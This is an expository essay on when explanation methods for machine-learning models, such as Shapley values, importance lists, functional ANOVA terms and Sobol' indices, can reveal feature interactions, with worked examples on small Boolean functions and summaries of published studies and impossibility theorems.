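# Which Forms of Explanation Can Show Feature Interactions

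## What a feature interaction is and when an explanation shows it

A machine-learning model turns inputs, called *features*, into an output. The features may be columns in a table, words in a sentence or patches of an image, and the output may be a price, a probability or a label. Two features *interact* when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. In a model that scores film reviews, the word "good" raises the score in most sentences but lowers it after "not", so no single number describes what "good" contributes.

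Researchers have devised many ways to explain what a model's features do. An explanation may be a list of importance scores, a linear formula, a decision tree or a plot. Only some of these forms can show an interaction, and a better algorithm does not change which ones. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) surveyed the field in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* and found that the most popular methods looked at features one at a time and ignored the joint importance of groups.

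Tsang and colleagues trace the idea of interactions to the nineteenth century, when John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran agricultural experiments at Rothamsted that covered combinations of treatments. Many later researchers preferred to vary one factor at a time. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1926 that only experiments covering the combinations give any information about interactions, and his objection also applies to explaining models.

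### The second difference

Take a model f with two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It has four possible outputs. When x2 is 0, switching x1 on changes the output by f(1,0) − f(0,0). When x2 is 1, the same switch changes it by f(1,1) − f(0,1). Subtracting the first change from the second gives the *second difference*:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

If this quantity is zero, x1 has the same effect whatever x2 is, and the features do not interact. Starting from x2 instead gives the same expression, so neither feature can be singled out as modifying the other. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states that in a linear regression on x1, x2 and their product x1x2, the coefficient of the product equals this quantity, computed from the average outcomes in the four groups.

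Four small functions will serve as test cases throughout.

| Function | Formula | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | x1x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | x1 + x2 − x1x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In SUM, each feature adds a half whether or not the other is on. In AND, the features affect the output only in combination. OR has a negative second difference because once one feature is on, the other adds nothing. The second difference for XOR is more negative still, because the second feature cancels the effect of the first. SUM, AND and OR all give 1 at the input (1,1), so that input is useful for testing whether an explanation can distinguish them.

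When features have more than two values, we can pick two values for each feature and compute the second difference over the four corners of the rectangle they form. A function of two features is *additive*, meaning it is the sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, exactly when this difference is zero on every such rectangle. A nonzero difference on any one rectangle is therefore enough to prove an interaction.

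Tsang and colleagues give the usual formal definition for larger groups. A set of features interacts in f if f is not a sum of functions that each ignore at least one feature in the set. The number of features in the set is the *order* of the interaction. By this definition, an interaction among three features implies an interaction between every two of them.

### Splitting a function into pure terms

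A second difference tests one pair. To describe a whole model, statisticians split it into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features together:

f(x) = f∅ + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f12(x1,x2) + …

This is the *functional ANOVA* decomposition, named after the analysis of variance. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) credit it to Wassily Hoeffding, who introduced it in 1948 for independent inputs, and to Charles Stone and Giles Hooker, who later generalized it to dependent inputs. For a model with ten features, the decomposition has 1,024 terms, 45 of which are for pairs. For twenty features, it has more than a million terms.

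Each term should contain only what the smaller terms do not account for, and is calculated by inclusion and exclusion. For two features, let F∅ be the model's output when both are absent, F1 the output when only x1 is present, F2 the output when only x2 is present, and F12 the ordinary output, with both present. The constant is F∅, the term for x1 is F1 − F∅, and the term for x2 is F2 − F∅. Subtracting these three from F12 gives the pair term, F12 − F1 − F2 + F∅. For three features, the three-way term is the output with all three present, minus the outputs with two, plus the outputs with one, minus the output with none. The results are called *pure terms*. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that game theorists arrived at the same numbers, which they call Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi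 dividends, with features as the players and the output as the payoff.

Suppose "absent" means "set to 0", and take the input (1,1). The pure terms, in the order constant, x1, x2, pair, are then:

- SUM: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0
- AND: 0, 0, 0, 1
- OR: 0, 1, 1, −1
- XOR: 0, 1, 1, −2

The terms in each row add up to the output, as pure terms always do, and the pair terms equal the second differences. But these terms apply to only one input. At (1,0) all four pair terms are zero, because x2 already has the value that represents its absence. Under this convention, an explanation of AND at (1,0) shows no interaction, even if its form includes a pair term.

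### Curves and output scales

A function can be nonlinear without containing interactions. In x1² + sin(x2), moving x1 from 2 to 3 adds 5 at every value of x2, and the same independence holds for any sum of functions of single features. A function can also have interactions while being linear in each feature, as x1x2 is when the other feature stays fixed. Interactions arise from applying a nonlinear function *after* adding the features up, as in Tsang and colleagues' example sin(x1 + x2). Neural networks do this constantly. A common unit in them adds up its weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. With suitable weights it computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is AND on binary inputs. A feature with only two values cannot have a curved effect, so with binary inputs any nonlinearity in the four small functions is an interaction.

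Interaction therefore depends on the scale of the output. On binary inputs, exp(x1 + x2) takes the values 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, so its second difference is about 2.95. Its logarithm is x1 + x2, which has a second difference of zero. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows this with 1,000 simulated points that have continuous features and random noise inside the exponential. Regressing the raw outcome gives a product coefficient of 7.4, more than eleven times its standard error. Regressing the logarithm gives a coefficient of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

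A cut-off can also create an interaction. If a classifier computes SUM and answers "yes" when the result exceeds 0.75, its answers are the same as AND. With a cut-off of 0.25, they are the same as OR. A correct explanation of the classifier's answers therefore includes an interaction, even though a correct explanation of the underlying score does not.

The choice of output scale also arises in ordinary practice. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines a classifier that is additive in its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a "yes") and computes a score for each feature, the Shapley value. A feature's score depends on that feature alone on the log-odds scale, but on all the others too on the probability scale. Similarly, the standard Cox model of survival times, used in medicine, is additive in the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of the event. Langbein,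 Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, proved that the same model contains interactions when expressed as a hazard or a survival probability, the quantities doctors tend to find natural.

Even the sign of an interaction can change with the scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither smoke nor asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times for people exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times for people exposed to both. If the effects simply added, the risk for both would be 30.9 times as high; if they multiplied, it would be 221.3. The second difference is therefore positive in relative risk (though not significantly so) and negative in its logarithm. The study was meant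 to decide whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on the number of extra cases, so the additive scale was the right one.

In real data, whether an interaction is detected can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports 188 significant interactions between sex and polygenic scores, which sum the effects of many genetic variants on a trait, across 32 UK Biobank traits on their default scales. Taking logarithms of the traits made 23% of these interactions non-significant, and at least one power transformation did so for 46%. The interaction for height was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not in log-centimetres (p = 0.09). The interaction for testosterone remained significant under nearly every transformation tested.

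Rescaling the output cannot remove every interaction. When a feature's effect changes direction, as with XOR, no increasing function of an additive score could have produced the pattern. Costantino and colleagues use XOR as their example of an interaction that survives every order-preserving rescaling. Berrington de González and Cox note that one could count only such reversals as essential, but they advise against it because reversals are rare and many interactions that matter in practice can be removed by rescaling. AND is an intermediate case. Applying a cut-off to SUM can produce AND, but rescaling AND's output cannot recover SUM, because AND has two distinct outputs and SUM has three.

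### What stands in for an absent feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to take its place. The choice is the *removal rule*. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods work by removing features and differ partly in how they do it. Three rules matter most here:

- A *fixed baseline* puts in a chosen value, such as zero or a grey pixel.
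- *Random values from the data* ignore the features that remain. The explainer averages the model's output over many draws.
- *Values that fit the remaining features* come from cases that share those features' values, again with an average over the outputs.

The baseline version of the decomposition goes back at least to Ilya Sobol' in 1969, according to *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) gives one formula for both fixing a feature and averaging it out.

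The rules give different results on the four functions. Each of the features x1 and x2 equals 1 in half of the cases. In the correlated rows below, the two features have the same value in 90% of cases.

| Pure pair term at (1,1) | SUM | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Random values, independent features | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Random values, correlated features | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.9 |
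| Fitting values, correlated features | −0.4 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.1 |

With independent features, the second and third rules give the same terms. The pair terms are a quarter the size of the baseline ones, and the one-feature terms change more. XOR's one-feature terms were both 1 under the baseline rule, but they become zero when averaged over random values, because switching a feature on raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half. SUM, AND and OR end up with identical one-feature terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that, with uniform inputs, AND and OR consist of the same one-feature effects plus the same XOR-shaped pattern with opposite signs, even though they look like two different kinds of interaction. Averaging can also move all the variation into a high-order term. For example, a function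 that is 1 when an odd number of three features are on has only a constant and a three-feature term under this rule.

One-feature terms shift in the same way in everyday regressions. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives an example that predicts pupils' reading scores from their mathematics and social-studies scores. The mathematics coefficient is 0.50 at first. Adding the product of the two scores to the model lowers it to −0.11, because it now describes the effect of mathematics for a pupil who scored zero in social studies. Measuring both scores from their averages brings it back to 0.48 and leaves the product's coefficient at 0.011.

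The last row of the table is troubling because SUM has acquired an interaction and AND's has changed sign. In SUM's case, if x1 is 1, x2 is probably 1 as well, so the expected output given x1 alone is already 0.95, and the same is true of x2. Given both, the output is 1. The pair term is 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.5 = −0.4, which reflects that the two features carry much the same information. That overlap is a fact about the data and would be there for any model that used both features. Fumagalli and colleagues show more generally that, when features are normally distributed, a linear function receives a pair term under the fitting rule whenever its features correlate, but receives none under the other two rules. The fitting rule can even credit a feature that the model ignores, as Langbein and colleagues prove for survival models in which an unused feature correlates with a used one.

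There are serious arguments for the fitting rule. Random replacement breaks the link between features, so the model receives combinations that seldom or never occur, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. Covert and colleagues also argue that averaging over fitting values is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. Which rule is better depends largely on the question. Fitting values are better for learning what information the features carry about the output. To learn whether the *model* combines its features, the baseline and random rules are safer despite the odd inputs they create, because the fitting rule finds an interaction in SUM.

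Another solution is Hooker's generalization, which replaces the rule for removing features with a requirement that each term be orthogonal to, and so uncorrelated with, every function of fewer of its own features. Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit formula for this version when the features are categories. For the correlated case above, it gives pair terms of 0, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.1 at (1,1), so SUM again has no interaction and the other terms have the right signs. The formula divides by how common a combination is, which makes these terms small at the common input (1,1), whereas AND's pair term is −0.45 at the rare input (1,0). *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a corresponding construction beyond the categorical case. Neither construction can distinguish functions that agree on all the data. If x1 and x2 always agreed, SUM, AND and OR would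 give the same output on every case ever observed, and the decomposition would no longer be unique.

### When an explanation shows an interaction

For a fixed output scale and removal rule, a form of explanation shows an interaction if it gives different explanations for two models that differ only in that interaction, and if the reader can tell from the explanation that an interaction causes the difference.

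Both halves are necessary. With independent features and random replacement, subtracting 0.25 from SUM gives a model that has the same constant and one-feature terms as AND and differs from it only in the pair term. An explanation made up of one-feature terms is therefore identical for the two models, so it fails. Another form of explanation lists how far the output falls when each feature alone goes from 1 to 0. At (1,1), it gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the shifted SUM and 1 and 1 for AND, so the explanations differ. But the additive model x1 + x2 also gets 1 and 1, so a reader cannot tell from those numbers whether the features work together or merely have large separate effects.

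A form of explanation that passes this test may show only that some interaction exists, for instance by reporting how badly the best additive model fits. Identifying which features interact is a separate task, and a harder one when there are thousands of pairs to search. Tsang and colleagues treat that search as one branch of the field and understanding a known interaction as another.

The sign and size of an interaction distinguish AND from OR, but they are easy to misread, because a positive interaction does not imply a positive output. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the words "not" and "bad", whose interaction raises the sentiment score in almost any sentence, although the sentence as a whole may still score negative.

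The hardest thing to show is *how* the features combine. A pair term of −1 from the baseline (0,0) fits both OR and "not both" (1 − x1x2). To tell them apart, the reader also needs the constant and the one-feature terms, or else the four outputs. Even a complete set of outputs describes only behaviour, because a network may compute AND by multiplying its inputs or by applying a threshold to their sum. Berrington de González and Cox similarly warn epidemiologists that a statistical interaction between two causes of a disease need not mean that the causes act on each other in the body.

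## One score per feature: importance lists and Shapley values

The most common explanation of a model's output is a list that gives each feature one number. For a refused loan, the list might give income −0.3, debts −0.2 and age +0.1. It has no entry for pairs, so any effect that two features have only in combination must either be included in their separate scores or be left out. Methods differ in how much of this combined effect they include.

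### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

The best-known scores are *Shapley values*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate, and a family of methods called SHAP applies them to features. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For d features, with F(T) as the output when only the features in the set T are present, the formula is:

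φi = Σ [F(T with i) − F(T)] × |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over all subsets T of the other features, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With two features, the formula for feature 1 is ½(F1 − F∅) + ½(F12 − F2).

Shapley values can equivalently be computed from the pure terms. A feature's value is the sum of its own term, half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every three-way term that includes it, and so on. A pair term enters the output only once both features are present, so the feature added second is credited with the whole term, and each feature is second in half of the orders. Similarly, each feature in a set of s is added last in 1/s of the orders, so its share of that set's term is 1/s.

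The table shows the scores for the four small functions at the input (1,1), first with the baseline (0,0) and then with random values for independent features. The two features have equal scores in every case.

| Function | Pure terms (x1, x2, pair), baseline 0 | Score of each feature | Pure terms, random values | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | ½ | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | ¼ |
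| AND | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3/8 |
| OR | 1, 1, −1 | ½ | 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | 1/8 |
| XOR | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 0, 0, −0.5 | −¼ |

With the baseline, SUM, AND and OR all get the same list of scores. XOR gets zeros, although changing either feature alone at (1,1) would switch its output from 0 to 1. Shapley's conditions guarantee that a feature that never affects the output scores zero, but a feature that does affect the output can also score zero.

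With random values, all four lists differ. AND's scores exceed SUM's because each feature receives half of a positive pair term, but a reader cannot tell this from the list alone. The additive model ¾x1 + ¾x2 − ½ matches AND's average output, its output at (1,1) and its scores of 3/8. Similarly, ¼x1 + ¼x2 + ½ reproduces OR's list, and 1 − ½x1 − ½x2 reproduces XOR's. For any list, some additive model gives the same scores, as long as each feature's value differs from its average. By the test in the previous section, a single list therefore does not show an interaction.

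Equal division is still useful because it gives the same credit to features that play the same role in a function. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) uses AND to compare ways of scoring features in decision trees, with equal amounts of data in each of the four leaves. In the version in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the tree predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 otherwise, so the average prediction is 20. Shapley values divide the difference of 60 equally, giving 30 to each symptom. An older method, Saabas, follows the tree down from the root and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. If the tree splits on fever first, fever gets 20 and the cough gets 40, although the two symptoms play the same role in the function.

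*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows what can go wrong with such an uneven split. Suppose a second tree adds 10 points for every patient with a cough. Cough now matters more than fever, but Saabas can give it less credit because a feature near the root gets little credit. Shapley values give cough 35 and fever 30.

### Adding a feature first or removing it last

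Shapley values average over all the moments at which a feature could arrive. Simpler scores use only one. Fumagalli and colleagues show that this choice determines how much of an interaction gets into a score:

- The *pure effect* is the change from adding the feature when all the others are absent. It contains the feature's own pure term and no interactions.
- The *full effect* is the change from removing the feature when all the others are present. It contains every term that involves the feature.
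- The Shapley value lies between them and is a *partial effect*.

An interaction among s features has a weight of 0 in the pure effect, 1/s in the Shapley value and 1 in the full effect. The paper's example is x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at the input (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, so each of the five terms equals 1. The pure effect of x1 is 1, its Shapley value is 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83, and its full effect is 3. Over all three features, only the Shapley values add up to the output, 5. The pure effects add up to 3 because they leave out the interactions, and the full effects add up to 8 because they count the pair term twice and the three-way term three times.

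Many familiar methods fit this scheme. *Occlusion* covers part of an input, such as a patch of an image, and measures the change in the prediction. *Permutation importance* shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. Both remove one feature and keep the others, so both give interactions full weight.

| Method | What it scores | What replaces an absent feature | Weight of an interaction among s features |
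|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute, for one feature | one prediction | fixed baseline | 0 |
| Baseline SHAP | one prediction | fixed baseline | 1/s |
| Interventional SHAP | one prediction | random values | 1/s |
| Observational SHAP | one prediction | fitting values | 1/s |
| Occlusion | one prediction | fixed baseline | 1 |
| PredDiff | one prediction | fitting values | 1 |
| SAGE | error over a data set | fitting values in theory, random values in practice | 1/s |
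| Permutation importance | error over a data set | random values | 1 |

Some scores credit a feature with more than the full value of an interaction. A common shortcut for neural networks multiplies a feature's value by the model's gradient with respect to that feature. This counts an interaction once for every power of the feature in it. For x1²x2 at (1,1), x1 scores 2, although the output is 1.

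### What a second list adds

Since the methods weight interactions differently, comparing two lists can reveal what neither does alone. These are the scores of each feature at (1,1) with the baseline (0,0):

| Function | Added first | Shapley value | Removed last | Removed last minus added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| AND | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

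The last column is the pair term. For AND, adding either feature alone doesn't change the output, but removing either one from the pair reduces the output to zero. With only two features, the two lists together give the size and sign of the interaction.

With more features, the difference is the sum of all the interactions a feature takes part in, so it does not show which features are involved. For example, x1x2 + x3x4 and x1x3 + x2x4 pair the features differently, but at (1,1,1,1) every feature in both functions scores 0 when added first and 1 when added last, and has a Shapley value of ½. Interactions can also cancel out. In (x1 − x4)(x2 − x3), each feature takes part in one positive and one negative pair term, so at the same input all three scores are zero for every feature.

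Fumagalli and colleagues computed all three scores for a language model that rates film reviews from −1 to 1. They used the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and replaced absent words with a mask symbol. The model rated the full sentence 0.81 and a fully masked one 0.54. The word "but" lowers the rating when it is the first word added, yet its Shapley value is positive. The change of sign indicates that "but" takes part in positive interactions with other words. To find out which, they had to compute scores for pairs, which were strongly positive for "bad" with "but" and for "but" with "enjoyable".

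Another approach is to look separately at the orders over which a Shapley value averages a feature's contributions. Gosiewska and Biecek (*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, 2020) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on data about Titanic passengers. The forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. The table shows the Shapley values and how many percentage points each feature adds when the explainer fixes the features in each of two orders.

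| | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, then class, then age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Sex, then age, then class | −19 | +48 | +27 |
| Shapley value | −9 | +24 | +41 |

Travelling second class counts against the boy in one order and strongly in his favour in the other. The Shapley value of +24 does not show this. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest drawing the spread over different orders as an error bar on each score. They call the spread uncertainty, but more data about the passenger would not shrink it, because the model and the passenger are the same in every order. For AND at (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), a feature's score is 0 in one order and 1 in the other, while for SUM it is ½ in both. A list with error bars can therefore hint that a feature interacts with others, but it does not show which ones.

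### Interactions that are not there

In the same paper, Gosiewska and Biecek made an early attempt to count how often interactions matter in practice. They trained four models on each of 28 data sets: a random forest and three boosted models, which add up many small trees of depth one, two or three. They explained 50 cases per model, 5,600 in all, with a method called iBreakDown, which reports a pair of features when their interaction is larger than the separate contribution of either.

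According to the paper's text, about 71% of explanations include interactions, but the counts in its tables add up to only 36%. On one data set where interactions improved the predictions, the method worked as intended. It found no interactions in the depth-one model, but found them in 18 of the 50 cases for depth two and in every case for depth three and the random forest.

The depth-one models are a useful control because each of their trees uses a single feature, and a sum of such trees is additive. The method still reported interactions in 205 of their 1,400 explanations, spread over eight data sets, including every case in three of them. The paper attributes this to correlations in the data, which is plausible because fitting values give even SUM a pair term when its features correlate. The output scale may also have contributed, because boosted classifiers of this kind are usually additive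 in the log-odds and not in the probability. Either way, the benchmark is poor evidence of how common interactions are.

Correlation also undermines the comparison of two lists, because it can make them differ even when the function has no interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues examined the additive function 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 with a fourth feature that the function ignores. Suppose every feature has an average of 0, a value of 1 in the case to be explained, and a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others. If removed features are replaced with values that fit the remaining ones, x1 scores 5.6 when added first but 0.07 when added last, because the other features already closely predict its value. The ignored feature scores 5.4 when added first and 0 when added last. Under the other two removal rules, the lists agree.

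The problem also affects scores that measure how well features predict an outcome. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of an exam in which doing the homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two, with no interaction. Students who did the homework tend to skip the session, which offsets the two points from attending, so attendance alone explains none of the variance in the marks. Once the homework is known, attendance explains a quarter of the variance. The session adds two points for everyone, but these scores make it look as if it worked only in combination with the homework.

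The reverse can happen too. In another of their examples, the outcome is x1 + x2 + √6·x1x2, and the features have a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and the two together explain all of it. The same is true of x1 + x2 with uncorrelated features. The interaction makes the features more useful together, the correlation makes them partly redundant, and the two effects cancel out. Even scores for every subset of features would be the same in both cases.

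König and colleagues solve this by fitting one more model, which cannot combine the feature with any of the others. Whatever the full model explains beyond this restricted one must come from interactions. They can then split each score into what the feature explains alone, what its interactions add, and what its correlations with other features add or take away. In data on California house prices, leaving out longitude or latitude reduced accuracy the most, and the split showed that these scores came mostly from interactions. Closeness to the ocean had a low score despite being a useful predictor alone, because the remaining features could replace it. The split does not show which features interact with longitude, so finding them takes a separate analysis of pairs.

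### Scoring the whole model

A score for a whole data set can measure how much of the variance in the model's output a feature accounts for. If the features are independent, each pure term contributes its own variance, which cannot be negative, so interactions cannot cancel out as they can in scores for one prediction. The table gives this variance, in sixteenths, for each feature of the small functions when the feature values are random and uniform.

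| Function | Added first | Removed last |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 2 |
| OR | 1 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 4 |

Statisticians call these two quantities the closed and total Sobol' indices, usually expressed as shares of the total variance. A gap between them means that a feature interacts, and XOR's features no longer look irrelevant. But squaring removes the sign of the interaction, so the indices can't distinguish AND from OR.

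Results are harder to interpret when features are dependent, and real features are seldom independent. Fumagalli and colleagues also analysed the Californian house prices, using random values for absent features. In a boosted-tree model, latitude and longitude each accounted for much of the variance alone, and their pair term was negative, which suggests that the information they provide overlaps. An area's median income accounted for almost nothing alone, so a list of pure effects would have made it look unimportant. But it accounted for a great deal when removed last, because it interacted with location.

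They then scored a neural network on the same data by its prediction error. Latitude and longitude had negative scores when added first, meaning that the network predicted worse with one of them than with neither, while their pair term was strongly positive. Knowing only one coordinate doesn't help when the other is random, because the combination may place the house in the Pacific. The pair term had a different sign in the first analysis, but that analysis used a different model and measured how much the output varies, not how accurate it is. The researchers advise caution with pure effects on error when random replacement breaks the links between features.

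### Why similar models receive different lists

A feature's Shapley value can depend on the value of another feature it interacts with, but a list of scores doesn't show this. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) uses this dependence to explain why models that make the same predictions receive different lists. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, so it doesn't depend on the other features. In a tree model that has learned an interaction, the score also includes a term that depends on the other feature in the interaction.

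AND makes this concrete. With random values for absent features, the score of x1 is:

½(x1 − ½) + ½(x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)

This gives x1 a score of 3/8 at (1,1) but 1/8 at (1,0), although x1 is 1 in both cases. Under the same removal rule, an additive model would give x1 the same score at both inputs. A reader who compares lists for many inputs can therefore detect an interaction that no single list reveals.

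Thackshanaramana compared four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, using only cases that all five models put in the same class. Agreement, measured as the correlation between two models' feature rankings, averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35% of all comparisons. For defendants whom a boosted-tree model and the logistic regression both rated as likely to reoffend, prior convictions ranked first in the boosted-tree model's explanation and age ranked first in the logistic regression's.

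Interactions are not the only possible cause of this large gap. Two models' Shapley values would be identical under a given removal rule if the models gave the same output for every possible input, but models can put a case in the same class while giving it probabilities of 51% and 99%. Trees can also learn curved effects of single features, which a linear model cannot, and the study does not separate these from interactions. Its theorem that the gap disappears whenever the true relationship is additive does not account for additive relationships that are curved. The results for neural networks also fit poorly with interactions as the explanation. In a smaller comparison, two networks of the same kind agreed at only 0.55, barely more than a tree model and a linear one at 0.53. Thackshanaramana suggests that training led the two networks to different solutions, and counts this as a limitation.

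### The case for lists

None of this makes the scores wrong. A list for ten features has ten entries, while few readers could use all 1,024 pure terms. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with all features absent, a property that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness. A reader can therefore see how much of the prediction to credit to each feature, with nothing left out or counted twice. Shapley values are the only method of division that is complete, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to features without effect, and adds up correctly when models are added together.

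Interactions also affect these scores. Leaving them out would often be worse. For example, with the baseline (0,0), the pure effects of AND's two features at (1,1) are both zero, even though the output depends only on those features. Dividing the pair term equally gives each feature credit for an effect it could not produce alone. For models without interactions, Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly.

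Scores mislead readers who take them as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. For both AND and OR, each feature scores ½ at (1,1) with the baseline (0,0), but switching one feature off lowers AND's output by 1 and leaves OR's unchanged. Theorems show that a wide class of scoring methods fails in the same way. Sarpong and Commey argue that scores are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

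A report could also print two more scores beside each Shapley value, one for adding the feature to an empty set and one for removing it from the full set. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, each of these scores needs the model's output for only two sets of features, while an exact Shapley value can need the output for all 2^d subsets of the d features. With a fixed baseline, any difference between the two extra scores would show that features interact in the model.

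## Proofs that a list of scores can fail to predict a model

If an explanation of a refused loan gives income a score of −0.3, the applicant may conclude that a slightly higher income would help. Researchers have proved several limits on what people can infer from such scores. Some of the proofs rely on feature interactions, but the best-known one does not.

### What one list reveals about nearby inputs

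*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some reference inputs, which may be a single baseline. It is *linear*, in the sense used here, if each feature's score in an additive model (a sum of one-feature functions) depends only on that feature's own function. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Together, the two properties determine every score in an additive model. A feature with the function g scores g at its current value minus the average of g over the reference inputs.

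Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading the scores as a hypothesis test. A reader uses the scores to decide which of two statements about the model is true, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the output" and "raising it slightly lowers the output". *Sensitivity* is the guaranteed chance of being right when one statement is true, and *specificity* is the guaranteed chance when the other is. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity that add up to 1, however biased the coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes of models, no way of reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a sum above 1.

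A small example shows why. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its value in the case to be explained is 0.5. Here are three possible functions for it:

| g between 0.4 and 0.6 | g elsewhere | g at 0.5 | Average of g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5 (rising) | x − 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 − x (falling) | −x | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 (flat) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.4 whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Shifting the outer parts up by 1 changes all three scores to −0.4, so the sign of the score doesn't show which way the output would move either. The functions in the table jump at 0.4 and 0.6, but steep slopes there would also work. For Integrated Gradients, changing g around the baseline is enough.

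The class of models must be rich enough to contain such functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear functions do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. The construction also fails for binary features. If a feature equals 1 in half of the cases, its score at 1 in an additive model is half the difference between g(1) and g(0), so the effect of switching it off can be calculated from the score.

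None of the functions in the table involves a second feature, and the proof also constructs a sum of one-feature functions, so the theorem is not about interactions. A list fails here because it gives only one point of a curve relative to the curve's average, while the reader wants to know the slope, which a plot of the curve would show.

This problem affects two practical tasks. One is *recourse*, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better result. The other is checking whether a feature that should be irrelevant affects the model's output, which means telling the flat row from the other two. For both, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on nearby inputs. In the example, the rising function averages 0.05 just above 0.5 and −0.05 just below it, and the falling function does the reverse. Less regular functions need more runs. They conclude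 that, once the task is defined, repeated evaluation can outperform many methods that are more complex. It requires access to the model, which an applicant with a printed list of scores doesn't have.

### Many lists and the additive check

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, object that a Shapley value is one point of a function and that critics should judge the whole function. They imagine collecting the lists of scores for every input that differs from the original in at most one feature, and call the collection a *trace*. In an additive model, plotting a feature's score against its value gives the curve g, shifted by its average. The trace would distinguish the three rows of the table, and adding the curves for all features would recover the model up to a constant.

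Their main theorem is that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models exactly when the class contains no interactions. The rebuilding argument proves one direction, and the AND function illustrates the other. With random values for absent features, x1 scores 3/8 at (1,1) and −3/8 at (0,1), and x2's score changes in the same way when x2 is switched off. Adding the two features' score curves to the average output of ¼ gives ¾x1 + ¾x2 − ½, the additive model that had the same list of scores as AND in the previous section. This model predicts ¼ at (1,0) and −½ at (0,0), while AND gives 0 at both points.

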